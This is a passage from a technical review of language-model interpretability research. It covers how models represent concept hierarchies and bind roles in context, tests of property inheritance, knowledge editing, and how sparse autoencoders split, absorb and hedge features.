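where hᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after allowing for the others. A strongly negative link is informative too. Latents for Monday and Thursday might seldom be active together precisely because they cover different parts of the same circle.

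In a test with latents for colours, days and temperatures, Ising links and conditional co-activation separated the three groups more clearly than the cosines between the latents' directions did. The test had only three latents per group, but it suggests that looking for a curved concept among latents that point in similar directions may fail. The Ising method also found an unexpected group of latents for measurement error and imprecision in science, so it can find some structure that nobody specified in advance.

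### Arrangements shared between models

If an arrangement reflects what models learn about concepts, different models should arrange the same concepts similarly. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They put about 300 words into fixed sentences such as "Thinking of the following concept: whale" and computed how similar the words' activations were in each model. On a scale where 1 means two models have the same pattern of similarities, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at matching depths.

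Scrambling the sentences lowered the agreement. The models also agreed more with each other than with word2vec or GloVe, so they seem to share a pattern that those co-occurrence-based vectors don't fully capture.

Context also changed words' activations in similar ways across models. Hu and colleagues measured how a word's activation changed when it appeared in a sentence about its category, its sensory properties or the feelings associated with it, instead of one that just named it. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variance in these changes. The researchers then predicted the change for a new word in one model as a weighted average of the changes for other words in that model, taking the weights from a different model. These predictions were consistently better than those made with shuffled weights.

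Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. Correcting for this with shuffled data removed much of the apparent agreement in overall structure between networks for different kinds of data, such as images and text. Agreement remained on which items are near neighbours, but not on local distances. Hu and colleagues applied the same type of correction to their comparisons of language models.

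### Recovering a category from some of its members

An auditor will rarely have a complete list of a category's members. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a method can recover a whole category's region from an incomplete list. The six categories are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For the first four, half of the tests leave out a whole subcategory, such as mammals, and half leave out individual members at random.

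Each method fits a shape to activations from just before the model names a member. The researchers then pick random points s from the shape and replace an activation h with

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs,

where α sets the strength of the intervention. If the shape is right, the model's answers to unrelated prompts should mention members from across the category. A judge model rates relevance, fluency and whether the answer still follows the prompt. A fourth rating measures how evenly the answers cover members and subcategories. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, from 0 to 2, so one low rating pulls it down sharply.

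These are the average scores for Gemma 3 1B.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Five kinds of flat region around the category's average | 1.54–1.59 |
| Mixture of local regions | 1.40 |
| Random points around the category's average | 1.39 |
| One direction, from a difference in averages | 1.04 |
| Directions of selected SAE latents | 0.99 |
| Asking for the category in the prompt | 0.98 |
| One direction, trained for steering | 0.68 |

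Flat regions with several dimensions did better than single directions, but much of their advantage came from their location. Random points around the category's average did nearly as well in this model, though much worse in the other three. The SAE directions started from the origin instead of the average, and starting there lowered the other methods' scores too. The score of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence about what the SAE's dictionary contains. In the larger models, asking for the category in the prompt generally worked better than any intervention.

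Fitting a curve requires members with a known order, so Appapogu and colleagues tested curves mainly on days of the week. In Gemma 3 27B, a curve fitted to all seven days scored 1.93, and one fitted with some days missing scored 1.84, the same as the best flat region. In Llama 3.1 8B, both curves scored lower than the flat regions.

Many methods also produced members that were missing from their data. For animals in Gemma 3 1B, the flat regions produced an average of 60 to 72 mentions of unseen animals, and the SAE directions produced 36. This doesn't prove that the fitted shape contains those animals, since a model pushed towards animals in general can name others from its own knowledge. The scores are even weaker evidence about relations between members. A method could get a perfect score on days of the week while arranging them in the wrong order, because the benchmark only checks which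 days appear.

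## Relations stated in the text being read

Training can store the relation between "owl" and "bird" in a language model's weights because an owl is a bird in every text the model reads. A relation such as "Ann manages Bob" may hold in only one email, and in the next email Bob may manage Ann, so the model has to pick up the relation as it reads and keep it in its activations.

As with the duck and the capybara, active latents for "Ann", "Bob" and "manages" fit both "Ann manages Bob" and "Bob manages Ann". To tell the two sentences apart, a model has to tie each *filler* (Ann or Bob) to a *role* (manager or subordinate), which researchers call *binding*.

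### Multiplying fillers by roles

In 1990, cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a general method called the *tensor product representation*. It gives every filler and every role a vector, multiplies each entry of a filler's vector by each entry of its role's vector to get a grid of numbers, and adds up the grids.

Let Ann be (1, 2), Bob (3, 1), the manager role (1, 0) and the subordinate role (1, 1). In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of each grid.

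| Sentence | Manager's grid | Subordinate's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann manages Bob | [1 0; 2 0] | [3 3; 1 1] | [4 3; 3 1] |
| Bob manages Ann | [3 0; 1 0] | [1 1; 2 2] | [4 1; 3 2] |

The first column of the sum is (4, 3) for both sentences. This is Ann plus Bob, which is all that an unbound list of names provides. The second column differs between the two sentences.

Taking the dot product of each row with (1, −1) recovers the manager, because that vector's dot product is 1 with the manager role and 0 with the subordinate role. The result for the first sentence is (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is Ann's vector, and the result for the second is (3, 1), which is Bob's. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) adds that a finished grid can fill a role in a larger one, as in "Carol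 knows that Ann manages Bob".

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and also tested whether it predicts the effects of interventions. They replaced activations from a sentence about an actor with activations from one about a linguist, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "actor" to "linguist". When they instead calculated the change from the fitted vectors, the effect was almost identical, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models. But this test changes the filler of one role and never exchanges two fillers, and a separate, unrelated vector for each word-role pair could also pass it. The better evidence for reusable fillers and roles is that the formula also worked for pairs left out of the fit.

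### Tags for things that belong together

A model could also bind two items by giving them the same tag. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA 30B short texts that place Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, then asked which city each person lives in. They proposed that the activation for a person or a country is a sum,

activation = vector for the item + vector for its *binding ID*,

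where the binding ID marks which pair the item belongs to. They estimated the difference between the first and second IDs by averaging over many texts. Adding this difference to the first item and subtracting it from the second should swap their tags.

| Intervention | Accuracy for first person | Accuracy for second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
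| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the original text, so a score near 0 shows that the model now gave each person the other's city. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The IDs also worked across tasks. In a version with three pairs, IDs estimated from questions about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the task's own IDs and 0.33 for guessing.

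A shared tag is enough to record that Alice lives in France, because only Alice can be the resident. For "Ann manages Bob", a shared tag would show only that the two people are linked, so the model would also need to mark which one is the manager.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that a small subspace of the activations holds the order in which items appear, and that changing this *ordering ID* changes what the model binds together.

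### Looking back for the answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) traces how a model uses ordering IDs to find an answer. The researchers wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked Llama 3 70B what one character believes a container holds.

In a *lookback*, the model copies an ordering ID to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits next to information the model may need later. The other, the *pointer*, goes to the token where the model will need that information. Attention heads then match the pointer to the address and fetch the information. The model does this twice, first to find whether the question is about the first or second drink, and then to fetch that drink's name.

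One of their interventions shows the pointer clearly. The original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the correct answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first. When they did this at layer 56 or later, the model output "tea", so the activation already contained the drink. Between layers 34 and 52, it output "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. The activation at those layers must have encoded something like "the first drink", which the model used to retrieve the drink from the original story.

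If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, another lookback lets the model add Carla's actions to Bob's beliefs. The researchers found where this link forms, but with only two characters they could not establish exactly what information it retrieves.

### Facts addressed by order of mention

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, October 2026) tested whether such an address works across unrelated texts. The models read lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", followed by a question about one person. Zhou measured how the activation at the last token changed when the question switched from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many lists to get an *ordinal vector*. Zhou then added this vector to the activation for a list with new names and foods, followed by a question about the first person. If the vector means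 "second fact", the model should answer with the second food on the new list.

The table shows how often the models gave the answer the intervention was meant to produce, averaged over all twelve moves between four facts.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ordinal vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Add a random vector of the same length | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
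| Insert the same list's activation for the other question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

Zhou also replaced the whole activation with one from a different list, where the question was about another position. The models then gave the item at that position in the original list in 80.9%, 72.0% and 51.3% of cases, and rarely gave the other list's answer.

The vectors encode the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the activation was closer to the average for the fact's place than for the name's place. Ordinal vectors chosen by the order of facts produced the intended answer in 65.3%, 34.0% and 12.1% of cases, while vectors chosen by the order of names never did.

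Sentences like "Alice loves Bob" need a second coordinate, because a question can ask for either person. Zhou found that the activations encode both the fact's place in the list and the argument that the question asks for. In Qwen, interventions succeeded in 82% of cases when they changed the fact and 52% when they changed the argument. These sentences were active, so the one who loves was also the grammatical subject and came first. The second coordinate could therefore represent a role in the event, a grammatical role or a place in the sentence.

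The effect is weaker in looser text. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the success rates were 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0%.

### Where order is not enough

Position also explains a model's answers less well in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms*, by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), reports that with 20 facts in a list, position explained only about 20% of a small Gemma model's answers for facts in the middle. There the model relied more on two other signals, one that uses the name in the question to find its partner and one that points directly to the answer word. A formula combining all three signals produced probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1 to the model's own. Position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for assuming every answer was equally likely. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

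Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that their models stored a family tree rather than just a list of names. The models read "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and the researchers replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a similar story about another family. The models then answered that Carol was Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the whole tree. With only a list, the replacement would have produced "Alice has daughter Eve; Beth has daughter Carol", which doesn't connect Eve to Carol.

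This is compatible with Zhou's result, because each of Zhou's facts was about different people, so a place in a list and a place in a network of relations would look the same. The two studies also changed activations in different places, Zhou's at the end of the question and Qin and colleagues' in the story. Both found a code that doesn't depend on the names, and Qin and colleagues found that it is added to the code for the name, as binding IDs are.

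Meaning also affects these codes. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) decoded two numbers from the activation for each attribute in a text, one for the entity it belongs to and one for the relation that connects them. The activations formed a rough grid, and moving one to another cell changed how strongly the model favoured that attribute as an answer. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", were close together. When the researchers changed which relations in the sequence had similar meanings, the relations that were close together changed accordingly.

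A model can answer correctly without binding tokens to roles. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary tokens. When every token could fill either role in training, swapping the model's internal representation of the roles flipped 98% of its answers. When each token always had the same role, the swap flipped almost none, although the model still scored nearly perfectly on ordinary tests. Similarly, a model that has only seen Ann as a manager could correctly name her as the manager without keeping track of who manages whom.

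### What a tool would have to look for

The ordinal vector is not tied to the meaning of a relation, so a tool that searches for a direction for "manages" or "Bob's manager" could miss it. When Zhou estimated the vector from lists about eating and rescaled it, it worked almost as well on lists about pets, jobs or cities as vectors estimated from those lists. A latent for it would be active on passages with no topic in common, so an automatic label based on those passages could easily miss the pattern. The vector's effect also depends on the layer. In a narrower test on Gemma, it worked in 44% of cases at one layer and in none at the next.

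The activations may still contain the relation's meaning. In a list where every fact is about eating, "eats" contributes equally to the activation for every question, so it cancels out when Zhou subtracts one activation from another. A tool would need to recover the address and then read the text there. Dai and colleagues did something similar for texts about a nurse and a CEO. From the activation for "female", they identified the right person about 95% of the time, whether or not the pairing matched the stereotype.

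### What a flat list can hold

Zhang and McCoy also built SAEs for their sentences with a separate latent for each pair of filler and role. This takes 159 latents for five verbs and 77 occupations that can be subject or object, while the tensor-product version uses 82 word vectors and three role vectors. The latents captured at least 98% of the variance in the three language models. Ordinary SAEs, trained without filler and role labels, also learned latents that separated most of the pairs. So in principle an inventory could distinguish "Ann as manager" from "Ann as subordinate", though the two entries would still be unconnected.

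Even these entries are not enough when a text contains two facts of the same kind. "Ann manages Bob and Carol manages Dave" has the same managers and the same subordinates as "Ann manages Dave and Carol manages Bob". Each entry would also need to specify the fact, as in "Ann as manager in the first fact". With 1,000 names, two roles and eight facts, one relation would need 16,000 entries.

Because the representations of names and tags add together, an SAE could instead learn one latent for "Ann" and another for "manager in the first fact", and both would be active on Ann's token. This takes far fewer latents, but it works only if the analyst records which latents were active on which token, because pooling them over the whole passage loses the pairing between names and tags.

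Neither kind of list includes the operation that matches a pointer to an address, since that happens in attention. The lists may also omit relations that the text only implies. In a story where Beth was Alice's daughter, Qin and colleagues replaced the activations for "Beth has daughter Carol" with those from a story where Beth was Alice's mother. The models' answers about Alice and Carol mostly still followed the original first sentence, so the models usually combined the two links only when a question required it. Before such a question, there may be no activation for "Alice is Carol's grandmother" that a latent could pick up.

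## Whether a model's inferences follow the hierarchy

The models in the family-tree experiments usually combined two links only when a question required it. A model might also combine the links it learned in training only when a question requires it. Its activations may place "robin" under "bird", but that link affects the model's inferences only if the model applies what it learns about birds to robins.

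The standard test uses *property inheritance*, the principle that whatever is true of a category is also true of its members. If a model is told that birds have the T9 hormone, it should infer that robins have it but not that bats do. The property has to be new, like the fish law in the whale example, so that the model can't have memorised the answer.

A model that extends a property from birds to robins might do so only because robins are similar to other birds. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) describes a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Steven Sloman. People extended new properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. Sloman concluded that people might be comparing categories by similarity rather than using a stored taxonomy.

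Category and similarity can conflict. In one set of similarity scores based on human judgments, "bird" scores 0.92 with "bee" but 0.82 with "penguin". A model should therefore extend a property of birds more readily to penguins if it relies on category, and more readily to bees if it relies on similarity.

### Invented animals

In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) used real properties but made-up animals. They gave 22 models pairs of texts, such as "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" and the same text with "penguin" in place of "robin". A model was right if it gave "can fly" a higher probability after "robin". In harder versions, they added a second made-up animal as a distraction.

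| Text | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| A robin can fly. | 67.1% |
| A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 59.2% |
| A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 47.2% |

In the last version, GPT-J scored 26 points below chance because it tended to assign the property to the most recently mentioned animal. Some correct answers also can't have come from the models' knowledge of robins and penguins. When models got the plain sentence wrong, for example by preferring "A penguin can fly", they still got the simple wug version right 41% of the time.

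*Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) repeated the hardest version on 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters. With six worked examples in the prompt, the models did about as well on invented animals as on real ones. But when the researchers asked "Which one of them has a flat tail?", several models chose the animal in whichever position had been correct in the examples. Instruction-trained models did better, though one still favoured the first animal regardless of the examples.

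### Setting category against similarity

Rodriguez and colleagues varied category membership and similarity separately. They asked four models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Half of their 4,032 pairs contained a category and one of its members, and half did not. Each half had equal numbers of similar and dissimilar pairs.

The models answered correctly for 79–85% of pairs. On average, they tended to answer yes for members, even dissimilar ones, and no for non-members. But similarity made a yes more likely in both groups, and Llama 3 8B tended to answer yes even for similar non-members.

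The researchers then looked for the part of the activation that encodes whether B is a kind of A. They used *distributed alignment search*, which learns a rotation of the activation space that puts this information into a few coordinates. Suppose the rotated activation is (−1, 0.4) for birds and cabinets and (1, 0.9) for birds and robins, and the first coordinate encodes the answer. Copying that coordinate from the second activation into the first gives (1, 0.4). If the model uses this coordinate, it should now predict that cabinets are daxable.

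The table shows how often these swaps produced the predicted answer. In the conflicting pairs, the members were dissimilar to the category and the non-members were similar to it.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Swaps, all pairs | Swaps, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

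The scores dropped on conflicting pairs, which should not have happened if the coordinates encoded only category. But the scores were not near 0, as they should have been if the coordinates encoded only similarity, which gives the wrong answer for every one of these pairs. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category and similarity are entangled in the models' activations. The size of the drop depends on the measure of similarity, and it was only three to five points when they used similarities from a language model's word vectors.

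The swaps were about as accurate as the models' own answers, so the drop probably reflects mistakes that the models already make on these pairs. This result doesn't show at which step similarity affects the inference. A model might not reliably classify penguins as birds, or it might do so but still be less likely to extend a property of birds to them.

Some reluctance to extend the property is reasonable, because "birds are daxable" allows exceptions, as "birds can fly" does. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) found that two Qwen3-VL models, like children, were most likely to extend a new property to a particular bear after "all bears", less likely after "bears" and least likely after "some bears". A stricter version of the similarity experiment would therefore use "all birds". Nobody appears to have repeated the causal experiment on models from 2025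 or 2026.

### Similarity without a link, and a link without similarity

A model can draw inferences that follow a tree without storing one. *Latent Taxonomies* trained Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B on text that listed the properties of eight invented entities but never mentioned categories. Closer relatives shared more properties. The researchers then taught the models an extra property of one entity. For that entity's closest relative, both models gave the new property a higher probability than properties of more distant entities. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text.

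Similarity is enough to explain this result, because entities in the same category always had more in common. The effect was weaker in larger models trained on the same data. They memorised individual facts faster, so learning the categories may have improved their predictions less.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested the reverse case, in which a model is given a link between categories but has almost no similarity to rely on. They took a hierarchy of 110 real categories, replaced its words with nonsense words and trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on short articles about it. For some categories, the articles named only the parent. A model that uses links could infer that these categories have all of their parents' properties.

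These inferences remained very difficult for Gemini after training, and putting the articles in the prompt barely helped. It did much better on two-step inferences about categories that the articles described more fully, especially with the articles in the prompt. This suggests that the extra facts explain much of the difference. But Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and the researchers scored the probability of each answer directly, so the model couldn't reason in writing first.

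### Changing what something is

Editing a model's knowledge tests the link more directly. If an edit makes a model classify cobras as dogs, the model should also conclude that cobras bark. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, made 976 such edits to Llama-2 7B without mentioning any properties of the new category. They tried ordinary fine-tuning, ROME (which changes the weights to replace one fact), and a prompt beginning "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog". They also gave 19 people the same task as the prompted model.

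| | New category accepted | Properties that should change | Properties that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| ROME | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Prompt | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| People | – | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Guessing would score about 0.25 on properties. After fine-tuning, the model nearly always called a cobra a dog but inferred almost nothing from that. ROME did better, so changing an animal's category can change some of what the model infers about it. Similarity could still explain this result, if ROME makes the activation for "cobra" more like the activations for dogs.

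A poor score after a weight edit may also be due to a fault in the editing method. The prompt result is harder to explain this way, because prompting didn't change the weights and Llama-2 still missed more than half of the properties that should have changed. No later study seems to have repeated these category edits on newer models.

Editing the category itself has a similar problem. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) describes using ROME to change the definitions of concepts. The edited model gave a concept's new definition but still counted its old members as members. For example, if an edit redefined "publisher", the model would still count the same companies as publishers.

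Researchers call the effects of an edit on other facts *ripple effects*. Some are desirable, such as a model saying that cobras bark after an edit classifies them as dogs, and others are damage. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that weight-editing methods scored below 50% on RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits that checks related facts, and that prompting did better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests newer models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but doesn't settle whether this has improved, because it scores related facts only for edits that succeeded, which were as few as 18 of 100 in some conditions.

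When knowledge is removed from a model, the unintended damage to its other knowledge seems to follow similarity. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from Llama 3 8B, then tested it on topics at increasing distances from the removed material. Accuracy fell most on the closest topics and less on more distant ones. For instance, removing knowledge of virology can damage a model's knowledge of allergies, which are not a kind of virus. The distances measure how closely topics are related, so this experiment can't show whether the damage also follows category links.

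### A hierarchy that goes unused

The clearest evidence that a model can have a hierarchy but use it badly comes from pairs of closely related models. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven language models with versions further trained on images and text. Without showing any images, they gave each model a written description of a scene, such as a dog on a surfboard, and asked whether the scene contained any mammals.

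The version with image training did better in six of the seven pairs. In most pairs, though, the two models did about equally well on direct questions such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" The researchers also compared the models' output layers in Park and colleagues' coordinates. In every pair, the similarities between concepts correlated at 0.95 or higher across the two models, and both models matched WordNet about equally well. This layout alone gives little reason to expect one model to answer better than the other.

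But the two models in a pair were not identical, and two of the pairs with the largest differences in performance also had the lowest correlations, 0.95 and 0.96. The researchers did not intervene on the layout, so they can't rule out that these small differences in layout matter.

Later layers may not use a layout that comes from word co-occurrence. The results for Qwen3 14B in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* are consistent with this, since decoding often worked where interventions failed.

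Memorised phrases may also interfere with these inferences. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested whether models adjust a general statement about a category to fit a specific case. For example, a model should give "fast" a higher probability after "Airplanes with strong engines are" than after "Airplanes are". The smallest Pythia model got this order right for 82% of categories and properties, but a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and OLMo 3 32B were right only about half the time. Mun and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the general statement more strongly. When they trained a small model from scratch, repeating the general statement made the model less able to adjust to specific cases, while a mixture of examples, exceptions and contexts helped.

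### Separating inheritance from similarity

To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change category while holding similarity fixed, and then do the reverse. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that initially classifies whales as mammals.

| Test | If the model uses the link | If the model uses similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Say that all birds are daxable, then ask about penguins and bees | Only penguins are daxable | Bees are at least as likely to be daxable as penguins |
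| Move "whale" from "mammal" to "fish" without changing which animals it resembles | Whales gain the properties of fish, including any introduced later | Little changes |
| Make "whale" more like fish but keep it under "mammal" | Little changes | Whales gain properties of fish |
| Say that whales are daxable, then ask about all mammals | Much weaker than the inference from mammals to whales | About as strong in both directions |

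The second and third tests are the most informative, but they require changing one factor without the other. Entanglement makes this difficult, and perhaps impossible in some models. The researcher would also have to check that the answer to "Is a whale a fish?" changes in the second test and stays the same in the third. Random changes of the same size should have no effect.

A model may well use both category and similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that in people, category might determine whether a property passes to something, while similarity determines how strongly. If a model worked this way, the second test would change its answers about whales from no to yes, while the third would change only its confidence.

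## Why flat sparse dictionaries lose general concepts

A researcher who wants to move "whale" from "mammal" to "fish" inside a model first needs a direction for each concept. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can supply directions, but their usual training objective discourages latents for general concepts. An SAE's dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly without containing a latent that is active on all mammals.

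### What the training objective rewards

As before, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of an activation x, and f₁, f₂, … are the strengths of its latents. Training minimises the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the *L1 penalty*, and λ sets its weight. The directions have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each token, which makes them *TopK* SAEs.

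Both designs favor dictionaries that rebuild the same activations with less total activity or fewer active latents. The objective does not depend on what a latent means or how it relates to the others.

### Splitting and composition

In *feature splitting*, a general latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several specific ones in a larger dictionary, as happened with the "San Francisco" latent in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe an earlier case where a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. The larger dictionary sometimes has no latent for the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits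 into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general.

*Composition* joins concepts that may be unrelated. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, but a blue square then activates two of them, each with a strength of 1. With nine latents, each combination can have its own. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles, a "blue square" latent needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, instead of a total of 2. A large enough dictionary can therefore lower its penalty by replacing "blue" and "square" with combinations, but then no latent is active on everything blue.

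### How "animal" loses its elephants

*Feature absorption* happens when one concept implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named it and proved that it lowers the training loss.

Let **a** and **e** be perpendicular unit vectors for "animal" and "elephant". Suppose 20% of tokens are about an animal other than an elephant and have activation **a**, 5% are about elephants and have activation **a** + **e**, and the remaining 75% have an activation of zero. The table compares two dictionaries. Each latent's strength is the dot product of the activation with the latent's *encoder direction*.

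| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary directions | **a** and **e** | **a** and (**a** + **e**)/√2 |
| Encoder directions | **a** and **e** | **a** − **e** and √2 **e** |
| Strengths on other animals | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on elephants | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 cost | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. On an elephant token, the absorbing dictionary's first latent has a strength of (**a** − **e**) · (**a** + **e**) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the second has a strength of √2, so the reconstruction is √2 · (**a** + **e**)/√2 = **a** + **e**. The sparsity penalty is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 for the faithful dictionary and 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 for the absorbing one.

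The first latent no longer activates on one in five animal tokens. Its strongest examples are still all animals, so an analyst would probably label it "animal", although it means "animal other than an elephant".

Training can reach this solution gradually. If the first encoder direction is **a** − δ**e**, with the second latent adjusted to keep reconstruction perfect, the cost of an elephant token is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so every step towards absorption lowers the penalty. (Chanin and colleagues' proof doesn't fix the length of the second direction, so in their version the cost falls further, to 0.25.)

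Adding a third latent would not lower the L1 penalty. When every latent's direction has length 1, the latents' strengths must add up to at least the length of the activation they reconstruct, just as a route with turns is never shorter than a straight line. The absorbing dictionary already reaches this minimum on every token, so no dictionary of any size can reconstruct these activations perfectly with a lower penalty.

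*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the problem is general. In a dictionary that is optimal for the L1 objective, no latent can be active only when another one is, unless the two have the same direction. "Labrador" and "dog" therefore can't coexist as a true child and parent. Dorrell tested 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early open model, and found no strict parent-child pairs on the kind of text used to train the SAE, though some did appear on code and on French and German text. A dictionary can therefore lack such pairs even if the model itself has a hierarchy of concepts.

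### Dictionaries that are too small

Absorption can occur only when the dictionary has one latent for the parent concept and another for the child. When the dictionary has room for only one of these latents, the SAE tends to mix the two concepts in it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this *hedging* in *Feature Hedging*.

They trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and child that occurred as often as "animal" and "elephant" in the example above. The latent should have learned only the parent's direction, but it also learned about a quarter as much of the child's. The learned mix is close to the single direction with the lowest reconstruction error, about 0.97**a** + 0.23**e**, which has an average error of 0.038, compared with 0.050 for **a** alone. That direction reconstructs elephants better than **a** does and other animals slightly worse.

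Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction term. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent it in this example, because the mixed latent is active on the same tokens as a pure one. Hedging also doesn't require a hierarchy, since a correlation between two concepts can be enough. If the concepts are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other.

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. Old latents that had contained parts of the newly represented concepts should then lose those parts. In Gemma 2 2B, they found much more hedging in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained with 65,536. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was active on "rel", an HTML attribute that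 links a page to style sheets and other files. This parent latent had contained part of the new latent's more specific concept.

Absorption generally gets worse as a dictionary grows, and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so changing the size tends to reduce one problem and worsen the other.

### Words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a task where the right answers are certain. Every occurrence of "short" is a word that starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is the child. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and trained a linear probe on the new word's activation to recognise each first letter.

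In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", where latent 1085 was active instead. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activation.

When the researchers then set latent 1085 to zero, Gemma became much less confident that "short" starts with S. Setting the latent to zero had almost no effect if they first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" part of a latent that anyone browsing the inventory would label "short".

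Their *absorption rate* measures how often this happens:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best single latent and add another only if it clearly improves classification.
2. Find words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much setting each latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter over the others.
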